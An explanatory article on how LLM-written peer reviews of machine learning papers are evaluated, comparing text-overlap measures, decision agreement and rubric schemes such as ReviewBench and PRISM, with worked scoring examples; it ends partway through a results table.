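# How LLM-written peer reviews score on rubrics, and which dimensions models fail

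## What is an LLM-written peer review, and why score it with a rubric?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. A few specialists read the paper, and each writes a report on its merits and faults. An editor (at a conference, an "area chair") then weighs the reports and recommends a decision. An LLM-written peer review is such a report, written by a large language model (LLM) from the text of the paper.

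Such reports are already common, both with and without permission. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in the anonymous survey that followed, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway. Another large venue, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), permits limited help, but its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers to disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote on their own. Some venues run a model themselves. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AAAI-26 conference put all 22,977 of its main-track submissions through an AI reviewer.

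### What a review contains

Much of the research on LLM reviewers relies on ICLR reviews because the conference publishes them, even for papers it rejects. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues collected more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. Papers typically had three to five reviewers, most often four.

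The ICLR review form has four text fields: a summary of the paper, its strengths, its weaknesses, and questions for the authors. Reviewers also give numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and their confidence, plus an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 the rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. In 2026 the scale changed to even numbers from 0 to 10.

A reviewer can fill in every field and still write a poor review, so ICLR also publishes a reviewer guide. In the 2026 guide, ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. Reviewers must then give one or two key reasons for their recommendation, with supporting arguments.

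The guide includes two detailed sample reviews. One reviewer doubts that the paper's Theorem 2 is new, names an earlier article that seems to contain it, and asks for an explanation of a step in a proof on page 18 that the reviewer could not verify. The other objects that the comparison in the last experiment is invalid because every method uses the same step size. These details let each paper's authors check whether the reviewer is right. An *evidence anchor* is a short quotation or a pointer to a section, table, figure or equation. *Grounding* is tying a statement to something that a reader can check in the paper or the literature.

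### How a model produces one

The simplest setup is a *one-pass reviewer*, in which a model receives the paper and some instructions and writes the whole review in a single answer, without tools. The instructions can be detailed: *TreeReview* (Chang et al., 2025) uses as a comparison system a one-pass reviewer whose prompt contains ICLR's reviewer guide and two example reviews, one leaning towards acceptance and one towards rejection. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that reviews written from simpler prompts are usually criticised for excessive praise, generic advice and ignoring the required format.

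Those complaints led researchers to fine-tune models, which means training them further on human reviews. OpenReviewer, for instance, is a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Peer Reviewing in Paper SEA*, first merged the human reviews of each paper into one standardised text and trained on that. Fine-tuning is good at teaching a model what a review looks like, but it is more doubtful that it teaches the model to examine a paper. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *REVIEWGROUNDER*, fine-tuned a model to write first drafts and describe it as having learned mainly the layout and phrasing of reviews. Human reviews are also uneven, and a model that imitates them reproduces their gaps. Some groups therefore add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reviews with desirable properties such as relevance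 and usable suggestions.

An *agentic reviewer* works in several steps, often with tools such as file access or literature search. In MARG, an early example, a leader model distributes chunks of the paper to worker models and consults expert models for particular tasks. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) assigns the main text and the appendix to different agents, adds an optional literature search, and has another agent write the review after the others finish reading. Kim and colleagues gave their agents the paper's supplementary files, figures and code as well.

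An LLM reviewer can criticise only the parts of a paper it can read. One early pipeline cut long papers to fit the model's input, so the model could not cite tables in the missing part. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the papers were text files that included tables and equations but not figures. Some weaknesses in LLM-written reviews may therefore come from the setup around the model rather than the model itself, and a fair comparison has to separate the two.

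### Grading by likeness to human reviews

Until recently, researchers mostly graded generated reviews by how closely they resembled human ones. The oldest measures count shared words. BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation; ROUGE dates from 2004 and comes from automatic summarization, as *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) recounts. Both work with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and in their basic form they differ in the denominator:

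- BLEU builds on precision: shared n-grams divided by all n-grams in the generated review. It combines the results for several values of *n* and penalises very short texts.
- ROUGE emphasises recall: shared n-grams divided by all n-grams in the human review. Many researchers report the F1 score, a mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a human reviewer wrote "The experiments are not convincing" and a model wrote "The experiments are convincing". All four of the model's words occur in the human sentence, so single-word precision is 4/4 and recall is 4/5, although the two sentences contradict each other. If the human instead wrote "Table 3 omits error bars" and the model wrote "The main results come without any variance estimate", the criticism would be much the same, but the overlap would be zero. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) treats both measures as secondary because they reduce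 quality to surface matching.

BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of words, so a synonym can count as a match. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (Yuan, Liu and Neubig, 2021) used it alongside ROUGE and human judgments. Chang and colleagues computed it for seven systems and variants on 80 papers, and all seven scored between 83.9 and 85.3. When they compared each generated review with human reviews *of a different paper*, the scores fell by only 1.8 to 2.6 points. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from the text being a review of a machine learning paper, whichever paper that is.

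A second family of measures leaves out the prose and compares the model's rating with the average human rating, or its recommendation with the conference's decision. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) evaluated the reviewing component of its automated research system this way. Using GPT-4o and combining five reviews per paper, the reviewer matched the accept or reject decision for 70 percent of a sample of ICLR 2022 papers, and for about 65 percent when the sample was balanced. Its ratings were also closer to the average human rating than individual human reviewers' ratings were to each other.

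These measures suit a system meant to predict decisions, but they reveal little about its criticisms, since two reviewers can both give a paper a 5 for different reasons, one sound and one mistaken. Two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, also show a serious problem with using those decisions as the target.

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees that did not see each other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the second.

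| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete sets of reviews or decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random, at the same acceptance rate | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the two committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

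The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but one would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence traced much of this disagreement to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a constant for the reviewer's leniency, and a remainder for the reviewer's opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Excluding leniency, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or half, of the variation. The other half is personal opinion, so a model that fails to reproduce it is not necessarily wrong.

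Raw agreement with accept-or-reject decisions is an even weaker measure. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23 percent of the duplicated papers. A program that rejected all 882 without reading them would have matched a committee's decisions about 77 percent of the time, as often as the second human committee did.

Some researchers now compare the criticisms themselves, which is much closer to the substance of a review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) uses an LLM to split each review into separate concerns, then scores the generated review by what proportion of the weaknesses human reviewers identified also appear in it. The human list is still the standard, so a correct criticism that no human raised gets no credit. A match also shows only that the topic is the same, even if the model gave no support for its point.

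### Grading by a rubric

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with a rule for giving points on each, much like a teacher's marking scheme for essays. Under a rubric, a review doesn't have to resemble another review to score well. Each quality that the rubric scores separately is called a *dimension*.

Take an invented paper that proposes a faster way to train an image classifier, and two criticisms of its experiments. The first is general: "This is a promising paper. Its experiments would be more convincing if the authors compared their method with a wider range of alternatives." The second concerns a table: "Table 2 compares the method with two baselines on accuracy only. Section 1 promises faster training, so the table should also give training times." (A *baseline* is an existing method against which a paper compares its own.) With 0 to 2 points on each of three dimensions, a grader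 might mark them like this:

| Dimension | General comment | Comment on Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 2 | 2 |
| Use of evidence | 0 | 2 |

The general comment is polite and clear, and it would suit almost any paper in the field. Its total of 4 out of 6 looks respectable despite this, which is a good reason to keep the dimensions separate. The comment on Table 2 gives the authors something to check and something to do, but its last 2 points depend on the grader having looked at the paper. If Table 2 already lists training times, the comment refers to a specific part of the paper but is false.

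Experts can do this grading, but they have limited time. Chang and colleagues had five experts compare reviews for 20 papers. For the full set of 80 papers, they used an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores reviews by a rubric. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the paper and the review with a list of eight dimensions, including clarity, specificity and evidence support. For each dimension, it wrote a short reason and then a score from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged three runs, which had an agreement coefficient of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

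That figure shows that the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about committees: two that accepted papers by the number of references would agree with each other and both be wrong. Wu and colleagues list some ways LLM judges go wrong, including a preference for longer answers and certain styles, and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. A rubric reduces the effect of such preferences, provided its criteria are concrete enough to check against the paper.

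ReviewBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, scores eight dimensions of a review separately. This lets researchers see which dimensions models fail, and whether stronger models or models that can open the paper's files still fail them.

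## How is a paper-specific checklist built and turned into a score?

ReviewBench starts from a *meta-rubric*, a set of general criteria that fits a review of any paper, and rewrites it for each paper in the benchmark. The resulting *paper-specific rubric* is a short checklist of what the judge should look for, based on that paper's claims, tables and comparisons. Li and colleagues automated most of this work with two open language models.

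### From human reviews to a checklist

The papers come from DeepReview-13K, an earlier collection of ICLR submissions from 2024 and 2025 with their reviews. Li and colleagues left out papers whose PDF yielded no text, papers that the authors withdrew or the conference rejected without review, and papers with fewer than three complete human reviews or with required fields missing. About 12,000 papers remained, and they drew a random sample of roughly 1,300. Each paper then goes through four steps:

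1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, merges the text of the paper's human reviews into one *reference review*.
2. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, reads the paper, the reference review and the eight meta-rubrics, and writes a checklist for each meta-rubric.
3. The system under test reads the paper and writes its own review. It sees neither the reference review nor the checklists.
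4. GPT-OSS-120B returns as the LLM judge. It reads the paper, the new review and the checklists, and gives a score on each dimension.

Every checklist item must be based on something in the paper, such as a claim, section or table, and a judge must be able to check it independently. The reference review serves only to ensure that the checklist covers the main issues human reviewers raised. If the checklist reused its phrases, a system could gain points by matching the human reviewers' wording, which was the problem with BLEU and ROUGE. Each paper's checklists are the same for every system.

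The reference review also includes the average human rating and the conference's decision. ReviewBench compares these with the system's rating and decision, but keeps the results separate from the rubric score.

Using GPT-OSS-120B for both the checklist and the marking is convenient, but if it misreads a table in step 2, it may misread it the same way in step 4, and nobody would notice. However, Li and colleagues compared the judge's totals with experts' ratings for 120 papers and found them close. They also used such rubrics to score reviews of about 1,700 papers from NeurIPS, CVPR and other conferences, so the approach is not limited to ICLR papers.

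### The eight dimensions

Li and colleagues drew on the reviewer guidelines of ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS to develop the meta-rubrics, then revised them with feedback from human experts. As an example, they print the finished checklist for a paper on compressing language models.

That paper is *SqueezeLLM*, in which Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) use *quantization* to store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with 3 or 4 bits each instead of 16. They argue that a model serving one request at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so storing them in fewer bits makes it faster. With 3 bits, each weight must take one of only eight values, and the method chooses those values so that the most sensitive weights change least. It can also store a small share of weights, 0.45 percent in the main experiments, separately at full precision. These are mostly outliers,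 weights far larger or smaller than the rest.

The table gives the eight dimensions in general form and what the printed checklist adds for SqueezeLLM.

| Dimension | What the judge checks in any review | What the SqueezeLLM checklist adds |
|---|---|---|
| Core contribution accuracy | Whether the review describes the main contributions correctly, especially in its summary and strengths | The choice of rounding values, the separate storage of outliers and sensitive weights, and the claim about memory |
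| Results interpretation | Whether it reads tables, figures and statistics correctly, without overstating them | Results at 3 and 4 bits, speedups on a particular graphics processor, and two further benchmarks |
| Comparative analysis | Whether it properly discusses the baselines and related work that the paper compares, and avoids unsupported complaints about missing comparisons | Four competing methods by name: RTN, GPTQ, AWQ and SpQR |
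| Evidence-based critique | Whether its criticisms rest on checkable content of the paper | Possible criticisms, such as the cost of one estimation step, and possible anchors, such as Eq. 2–4, Fig. 2 and Table 1 |
| Critique clarity | Whether the authors can tell what to improve and how | Which model sizes, tables or steps a criticism concerns |
| Completeness coverage | Whether it covers method, theory, experiments and related work | The argument about memory and the code that runs the compressed model |
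| Constructive tone | Whether it is professional and aims at improvement | Very little: a balance of strengths and criticism |
| False or contradictory claims | Whether it mentions content that the paper lacks, calls something missing that is there, or contradicts the paper's results, conclusions or design choices | The same faults, applied to SqueezeLLM |

Comparative analysis mainly covers comparisons already in the paper, so a reviewer gets no obvious reward for pointing out an important competitor that the authors overlooked. A *false claim of absence*, which is a criticism that something is missing from a paper when it is there, counts under false or contradictory claims. Comparative analysis covers the special case in which the supposedly missing item is a comparison.

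Evidence-based critique applies only to criticisms. A review can summarise the experiments with a dozen correct numbers and still score 0 on it if none of the weaknesses it lists cites any evidence.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two reviews of a paper on SEA, a method for making part of a language model more efficient. The review from ReviewGrounder, their own multi-step system, includes the criticism that Section 3.1 describes a small three-layer network without giving its kernel sizes, strides, padding or channel counts. They contrast this with lines from DeepReviewer-14B, a fine-tuned model, such as "The paper lacks a clear and detailed explanation".

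The full reviews differ less than the selected lines suggest. DeepReviewer-14B also lists kernel sizes, channels and padding among the missing details, so the two systems make nearly the same criticism of that network. ReviewGrounder also names the section where the problem occurs, which is useful. DeepReviewer-14B attributes the criticism to a "reviewer 3" who does not exist.

One of ReviewGrounder's anchors is "Fig. exp.figure.complexity", which looks like an internal label from the paper's source files. A judge that reads the same text can match the label, but a person with the printed paper would have to guess which figure it means.

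### The scoring rule

On seven of the dimensions, the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points:

- **2:** the review correctly covers all the key points on the checklist, or all but a minor one that does not affect the criterion, and makes no material error.
- **1:** the review correctly covers at least half of the key points and makes no material error.
- **0:** the review covers none of the key points, or makes a material error on that dimension.

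False or contradictory claims can only lose points:

- **0:** the review has none of the listed faults.
- **−1:** the review has at least one of them.
- **−2:** the review has several, or a single severe one, such as inventing content or directly contradicting a stated result.

The total is the plain sum of the eight scores, so it runs from −2 to 14.

A review that makes a material error scores 0, however many key points it covers. For example, a review that gets five of six key points right but makes a material error on the sixth scores the same as one that covers none of them. The rule does not define "material" any further, so scores depend a good deal on how strictly the judge reads it.

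One false statement can also count twice. If a review wrongly claims that the SqueezeLLM paper has no comparison with AWQ, its comparative analysis score drops to 0 and it loses another point or two for the false claim. A review can lose up to 4 of the 14 points this way for a single sentence. A vague review is unlikely to lose points like this because it makes few claims that could be wrong.

The published rule also doesn't say what score a review gets for covering some of the key points but fewer than half. If there are six key points, a score of 0 requires covering none and a score of 1 requires covering at least three, so a review that covers one or two fits neither. One judge might round down to 0 and another up to 1, which could shift the average considerably on a dimension where most reviews make only one or two of the expected points.

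In the total score, every dimension except false claims has the same maximum, so a polite tone counts as much as a correct account of the paper's contribution. Because nearly every model gets almost full marks for tone, most totals include about 2 points that are unrelated to the paper's content. Li and colleagues therefore also report the eight scores separately. These are averages over many papers, so an average of 1 can mean a 1 on every paper, or a 2 on half of them and a 0 on the rest.

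### Two invented criticisms of SqueezeLLM

To score a criticism of SqueezeLLM, it helps to know a little more about how the method chooses its rounding values. In Eq. 4, Kim, Hooper and colleagues look for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

F₁ × (w₁ − Q(w₁))² + F₂ × (w₂ − Q(w₂))² + …

Here w₁ is a weight, Q(w₁) is its rounded value, and F₁ is an estimate of how sensitive the model is to changes in that weight. This estimate, the *Fisher information*, is the average squared gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the weight. A rounding error of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum if F₁ is 10, but 0.01 if F₁ is 1. The method therefore places the rounding values close to the sensitive weights. The authors estimated the Fisher information from 100 samples of text.

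Both of the following criticisms are invented, and both concern the cost of the method.

An example of a general criticism is "The method is promising, but the paper does not analyse its computational cost in enough depth. A more thorough analysis would strengthen the work."

The criticism of Eq. 4 reads, "Eq. 4 needs the Fisher information of every weight, which the authors estimate from 100 samples (Section 5.1). Table 3 gives the time for generating text, but the paper does not say how long this estimation takes. Please report it for the 7B and 65B models."

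The Eq. 4 criticism is correct for the October 2023 version of the paper, which doesn't report how long the estimation takes. Kim, Hooper and colleagues added a table of these times in a 2024 version. The estimation takes 0.3 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.5 minutes for the 65-billion-parameter model. The same criticism of the later version would be a false claim of absence.

If each criticism were the only one in a review, a judge could mark them like this:

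| Dimension | General criticism | Eq. 4 criticism, 2023 version | Eq. 4 criticism, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive tone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critique clarity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence-based critique | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| False or contradictory claims | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 3 |

All three columns get full marks for tone. The general criticism gets 1 for clarity because the authors learn that the problem is cost, but not which step or model size the reviewer means. It gets 0 for evidence because it points to nothing in the paper.

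The Eq. 4 criticism earns 6 points when it is true and 3 when it is false, even though its wording and anchors are the same. A judge who only looked for equation numbers would give it 6 points in both cases. The general criticism earns 3 points with either version, because "in enough depth" is a matter of opinion and hard to refute.

The score of 2 for evidence-based critique depends on what counts as a key point. The checklist mentions three possible criticisms: the cost of estimating the Fisher information, the efficiency of the code, and missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes). If these are only examples, and the requirement is that each criticism has an anchor, the Eq. 4 criticism fully meets it. If they are three key points, the Eq. 4 criticism covers only one of them, and the score falls between 0 and 1. Which reading is correct is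 unclear from the printed checklist, which Li and colleagues label as being for display and guidance, not automated scoring.

### What a checklist catches that a general criterion misses

The checklist most clearly helps a judge notice omissions. In another invented example, a review sums up SqueezeLLM like this: "The paper argues that memory limits the speed of language models, and places the rounding values close to the most sensitive weights." A judge who had only the general criterion for core contribution accuracy might well give this summary a 2, because both statements are correct. But the checklist also lists the separate storage of outliers, which the summary leaves out, so the review covers two of the three key points and gets a 1.

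It is also harder for a generic review to score well on a checklist than on BERTScore. On ReviewBench, a review that would suit any paper can still earn points for tone, but it is unlikely to mention RTN, GPTQ, AWQ and SpQR by chance.

A paper-specific checklist helps more on some of the eight dimensions than on others. The benefit is large for contributions, results and comparisons, where the right answer differs from paper to paper. It can add little for tone, where the SqueezeLLM checklist hardly differs from the general criterion.

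The paper's own claims are a questionable standard, though, because a good reviewer sometimes has to dispute them. Kim, Hooper and colleagues call their 3-bit compression "lossless" in their abstract, but their main results are only close to that. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises from 7.08 for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 7.75 at 3 bits, or to 7.56 when the outliers and most sensitive weights are stored separately. A reviewer could fairly cite these numbers to object to the word "lossless".

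The rubric may not reward this objection. The general criterion for false or contradictory claims penalises reviews that contradict the paper's stated conclusions. The SqueezeLLM checklist goes further and requires, under comparative analysis, that the review reflect the authors' claims of superiority. A sensible judge would probably tell a justified objection from a misreading, but the written criteria do not make that distinction.

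### What the checklist inherits from human reviewers

GPT-OSS-120B writes each checklist with access to the merged human review, so the reviewers' interests influence what counts as a key point. If they all asked about running costs, the checklist will probably include costs. A mistake in a proof that none of them noticed appears only if the model finds it. If the checklist omits the mistake, a system that spots it may get little credit, although a well-anchored criticism should still help its score for evidence. Reviewers' own mistakes are a smaller danger because every item has to be verifiable in the paper.

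Merging the reviews also favours points on which reviewers agree. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because it reduces the influence of one reviewer's peculiar judgment, and reviewers' scores do depend a good deal on personal opinion. But sometimes only the reviewer who knows the technique well notices a serious error, and a summary that favours consensus could play down that comment.

To see how much the merging matters, Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation with checklists based on only one human review, chosen at random, for each paper in ReviewBench. They scored ReviewGrounder and, for comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model that writes its first drafts.

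ReviewGrounder scored 10.33 out of 14, compared with 10.77 when the reference merged several reviews. The drafting model alone scored 7.78, so even without merging, ReviewGrounder has a large lead of about 2.5 points.

This is reassuring about large differences between systems, but less so about small ones. Changing the reference moved ReviewGrounder's total by 0.44 points, and several other systems on ReviewBench are closer together than that, so their order could change if the new reference affected them unequally. The test also compares only two systems, one of which is a component of the other. It reports averages over all the papers, which could stay almost the same even if two checklists for the same paper differed a good deal.

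Both versions of the test use at least one human review, so neither shows what checklists GPT-OSS-120B would write from the paper alone. This would be worth testing, because if those checklists were much the same, human reviewers would have little influence on the scores, and the standard would mostly be the model's reading of the paper.

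## How do other scoring schemes define evidence and depth?

On ReviewBench, a review earns points for evidence when its criticisms rest on content in the paper that readers can check. Other researchers use "evidence" to mean an overall impression of the review, agreement with human reviewers, or any pointer, accurate or not. The same review can therefore score well for evidence in one study and badly in another.

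### One mark for the whole review

In the simplest scheme, a judge reads the whole review and gives it one mark per dimension. *TreeReview* uses this scheme, with marks from 0 to 10. The "Evidence Support" mark depends on whether the review refers to specific examples, sections or data from the paper, and whether it represents them faithfully. The "Technical Depth" mark depends on how well the review demonstrates understanding of the paper and whether it identifies subtle but important problems. Every dimension uses the same five descriptions, from "severely deficient" for 0–2 to "excellent" for 9–10.

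A single mark for evidence has to cover both the number of references and their accuracy. A 6 could mean a few references, all correct, or many references, some of them wrong. Small differences are also hard to interpret. The TreeReview system, which breaks reviewing into a tree of smaller questions, beat the best comparison system by 12.27 percent on specificity but only 4.16 percent on evidence. On a scale that ends at 10, the evidence gain is at most 0.4 points, and there is no way to convert that into a number of evidence anchors.

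Kirtani, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewEval*, divide depth into five parts. LLM judges give up to 3 points for each of the following:

- comparison with existing literature
- identification of logical gaps
- scrutiny of the methods
- interpretation of the results
- assessment of the theoretical contribution

The depth score is the sum divided by 15, so a review with 2, 1, 3, 2 and 0 points gets 8/15, or 0.53. This rewards a review for discussing many aspects of a paper in detail, but none of the five parts requires it to cite a section or table. Because the list is fixed, a review that sensibly says nothing about theory when a purely applied paper has none to assess cannot score above 0.80.

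Kirtani and colleagues measure factual correctness separately, by imitating the *rebuttal*, in which authors answer their reviewers. A model turns a claim from the review into a question, splits it into smaller questions, and searches the paper for passages that answer them. It then writes a rebuttal from the answers, and a judge decides whether the rebuttal supports or contradicts the claim. The search is the weak point, because if it misses the passage that describes an experiment, a reviewer's false claim that the experiment is missing can pass as correct.

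In their test on 16 NeurIPS 2024 papers, a high depth score did not always come with a high correctness score. The multi-agent system MARG, running on GPT-4o-mini, had the highest depth score, 0.70, compared with 0.63 for human experts. Its correctness score was only 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the experts. The other nine AI set-ups all had lower depth scores than MARG, but seven of them were more often correct. Sixteen papers are too few to rank similar systems, but the gap in correctness between MARG and the experts is large.

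Their measure of actionable advice is more lenient. A suggestion can earn one point each for being specific, being feasible and explaining how to carry it out, and a single point makes it count as actionable. "Run more experiments" could qualify just by being feasible.

### Agreement with at least one human reviewer

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, return to comparison with human reviews, but compare single points instead of wording. Their scheme has five dimensions:

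- **Content faithfulness:** how closely the summary resembles passages of the paper, using numerical representations of the text
- **Argumentative alignment:** how far the strengths and weaknesses match those that human reviewers listed
- **Focus consistency:** whether the review divides its attention among topics such as novelty and experiments as human reviewers do
- **Question constructiveness:** whether the questions make sense given what the paper contains
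- **AI-likelihood:** how formulaic the text appears to a program that detects machine writing

To measure argumentative alignment, the model Qwen3-235B splits every review into single points and matches them across reviews. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's points that match a point from any human reviewer. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that it is impractical to expect one review to cover everything that several experts noticed, so their *Max-Recall* rule calculates recall against each human reviewer separately and keeps the highest value.

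Suppose three reviewers list 4, 5 and 3 weaknesses, all different, and the AI review matches 3, 1 and 1 of them. Recall is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.33, so the Max-Recall score is 0.75. Pooling all 12 weaknesses would give 5/12, or 0.42. Max-Recall is fairer to a review that resembles one sensible expert. But it also makes short human reviews very influential, because if one reviewer lists a single weakness and the AI review mentions it, the score is 1.

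The test set had 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. These are some of the results:

| Reviewer | Weakness recall | Weakness precision | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Human experts | – | – | 0.45 |

About four in five of the weaknesses that GPT-5.2 listed matched no point made by a human reviewer. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its longer and more varied critiques, which is plausible, although some of the unmatched points may be wrong. They also found that models with higher weakness recall tended to give ratings closer to the human ones (the correlation between recall and rating error was −0.78). However, recall is a poor measure of evidence, since a point needs no support to count as a match.

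The question score does involve the paper. If a question asks the authors to explain something, the relevant material must be in the paper, and if it asks them to add something, that thing must be absent. The score can therefore catch a false claim of absence phrased as a question. However, Li, Ma and colleagues remove the related work section, appendix and references before this check, so a request for an experiment that is already in the appendix would count as a useful question. Oddly, Llama 3.1 70B has the highest question score, well above the human experts, even though it shares the lowest weakness recall in the study. The researchers say that the score separates models poorly.

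### How PRISM calculates depth

*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only to split the review into small units and label them. A formula then turns the labels into a score, instead of the judge giving an overall mark, so readers can see where a score comes from.

For depth, the judge first divides the summary, strengths and weaknesses into units of argument. It labels each unit as a *claim*, which is a point that needs support, or a *premise*, which supports a claim. "The proposed method is not novel" is a claim, and a statement that Smith et al. published a similar design in 2023 is a premise. The judge then grades every premise:

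- **0:** it is vague, such as a mention of "the datasets" or "past research"
- **1:** it points to something in the manuscript, such as Equation 4 or Table 2
- **2:** it points to something outside the manuscript, such as an earlier article, a known model or a public benchmark

Let R be the share of units that are premises, and S the mean grade of the premises divided by 2. Both lie between 0 and 1, and depth is their harmonic mean:

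depth = 2RS / (R + S)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a review needs both a high share of premises and high grades to score well on depth. Suppose a review has 10 units, 4 of which are premises with grades 0, 1, 1 and 2. Then R is 4/10 = 0.4. The mean grade is 1, so S is 0.5, and depth is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.44.

The score would be the same if all four premises pointed to the manuscript, because one vague premise and one external premise average to a grade of 1. If all four pointed to outside literature, S would be 1 and depth would rise to 0.57.

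A review that cites only the manuscript cannot have an S above 0.5, so its depth is at most 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Reaching that maximum would require every unit to be a premise (R = 1), leaving no claims for the premises to support. With equal numbers of premises and claims, the maximum is 0.50. A reviewer who carefully checks a paper's tables and proofs can therefore score lower than one who mentions well-known models and benchmarks.

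The grade also doesn't depend on whether a premise is true. In the printed prompt for this step, the judge receives the review and a list of premises, but not the paper. The invented criticism of Eq. 4 in SqueezeLLM would earn the same credit for its pointers whether the review was of the 2023 version, for which it was correct, or the 2024 version, for which it was false.

In PRISM, premises also don't have to support a criticism. In one of its case studies, a human reviewer's sentence "The model achieves top performance on the MTEB benchmark" received a 2. The sentence only repeats a result of the paper under review, but it names a public benchmark. On ReviewBench, it could raise the review's score for interpreting results, but it would add nothing to the score for evidence-based critique.

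### PRISM's results for depth

Loc and colleagues scored reviews of 1,000 papers, 200 each from ICLR 2024, 2025 and 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. They compared human reviews with five systems:

- **CycleReviewer**, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters
- **DeepReview**, which uses the same DeepReviewer-14B model as in the ReviewBench example, with a literature search
- **SEA**, the model fine-tuned on merged human reviews
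- **Reviewer2**, which first writes questions about the paper and then a review that answers them
- **TreeReview**

The last two are prompting methods, and Loc and colleagues ran them on Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. The TreeReview results therefore do not apply to the version in the original study, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five systems received each paper's text and tables but not its figures.

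| Reviewer | Share of premises (R) | Mean grade ÷ 2 (S) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.567 | 0.475 | 0.494 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.614 | 0.438 | 0.484 |
| DeepReview | 0.596 | 0.444 | 0.483 |
| SEA | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.389 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.398 | 0.431 | 0.377 |
| TreeReview | 0.333 | 0.450 | 0.359 |

The depth column averages the scores of individual papers, so it differs slightly from the result of applying the formula to the average R and S. CycleReviewer and DeepReview did not differ significantly from humans at any of the five venues, while the other three systems scored significantly lower at all of them.

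S ranges only from 0.431 to 0.475, which corresponds to an average grade of a little under 1, so human and AI reviewers hardly differ in how specific their premises are. Almost all of the difference in depth comes from R, which depends on which sentences the judge classifies as premises.

Those decisions can be questionable. In the case study with the MTEB sentence, the human reviewer's list of the paper's techniques counts as a set of premises, while Reviewer2's sentence introducing the same method counts as a claim, as do most of its other summary sentences. Only 7 of Reviewer2's 46 units are premises, which gives it a depth of 0.18, compared with 0.58 for the humans. Both texts contain plain summary, but it raises the human score and lowers Reviewer2's. Reviewer2's review may still well be shallow, since it mostly retells the paper.

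The topic labels are easier to interpret. TreeReview devoted 24 percent of its units to clarity and presentation and 19 percent to experiments, compared with 12 percent and 30 percent for humans. For a paper whose method trains a single linear layer, its review cited a threat to reproducibility without naming anything missing.

### Novelty, flaws and constructiveness

PRISM's other measures each use a different kind of evidence. The table shows the averages over the five venues.

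| Reviewer | Novelty | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Order of flaws | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.787 | 0.343 | 0.281 | 0.973 | 0.566 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.784 | 0.240 | 0.186 | 0.971 | 0.527 |
| DeepReview | 0.759 | 0.332 | 0.228 | 0.967 | 0.634 |
| SEA | 0.833 | 0.222 | 0.247 | 0.977 | 0.498 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.787 | 0.591 | 0.459 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
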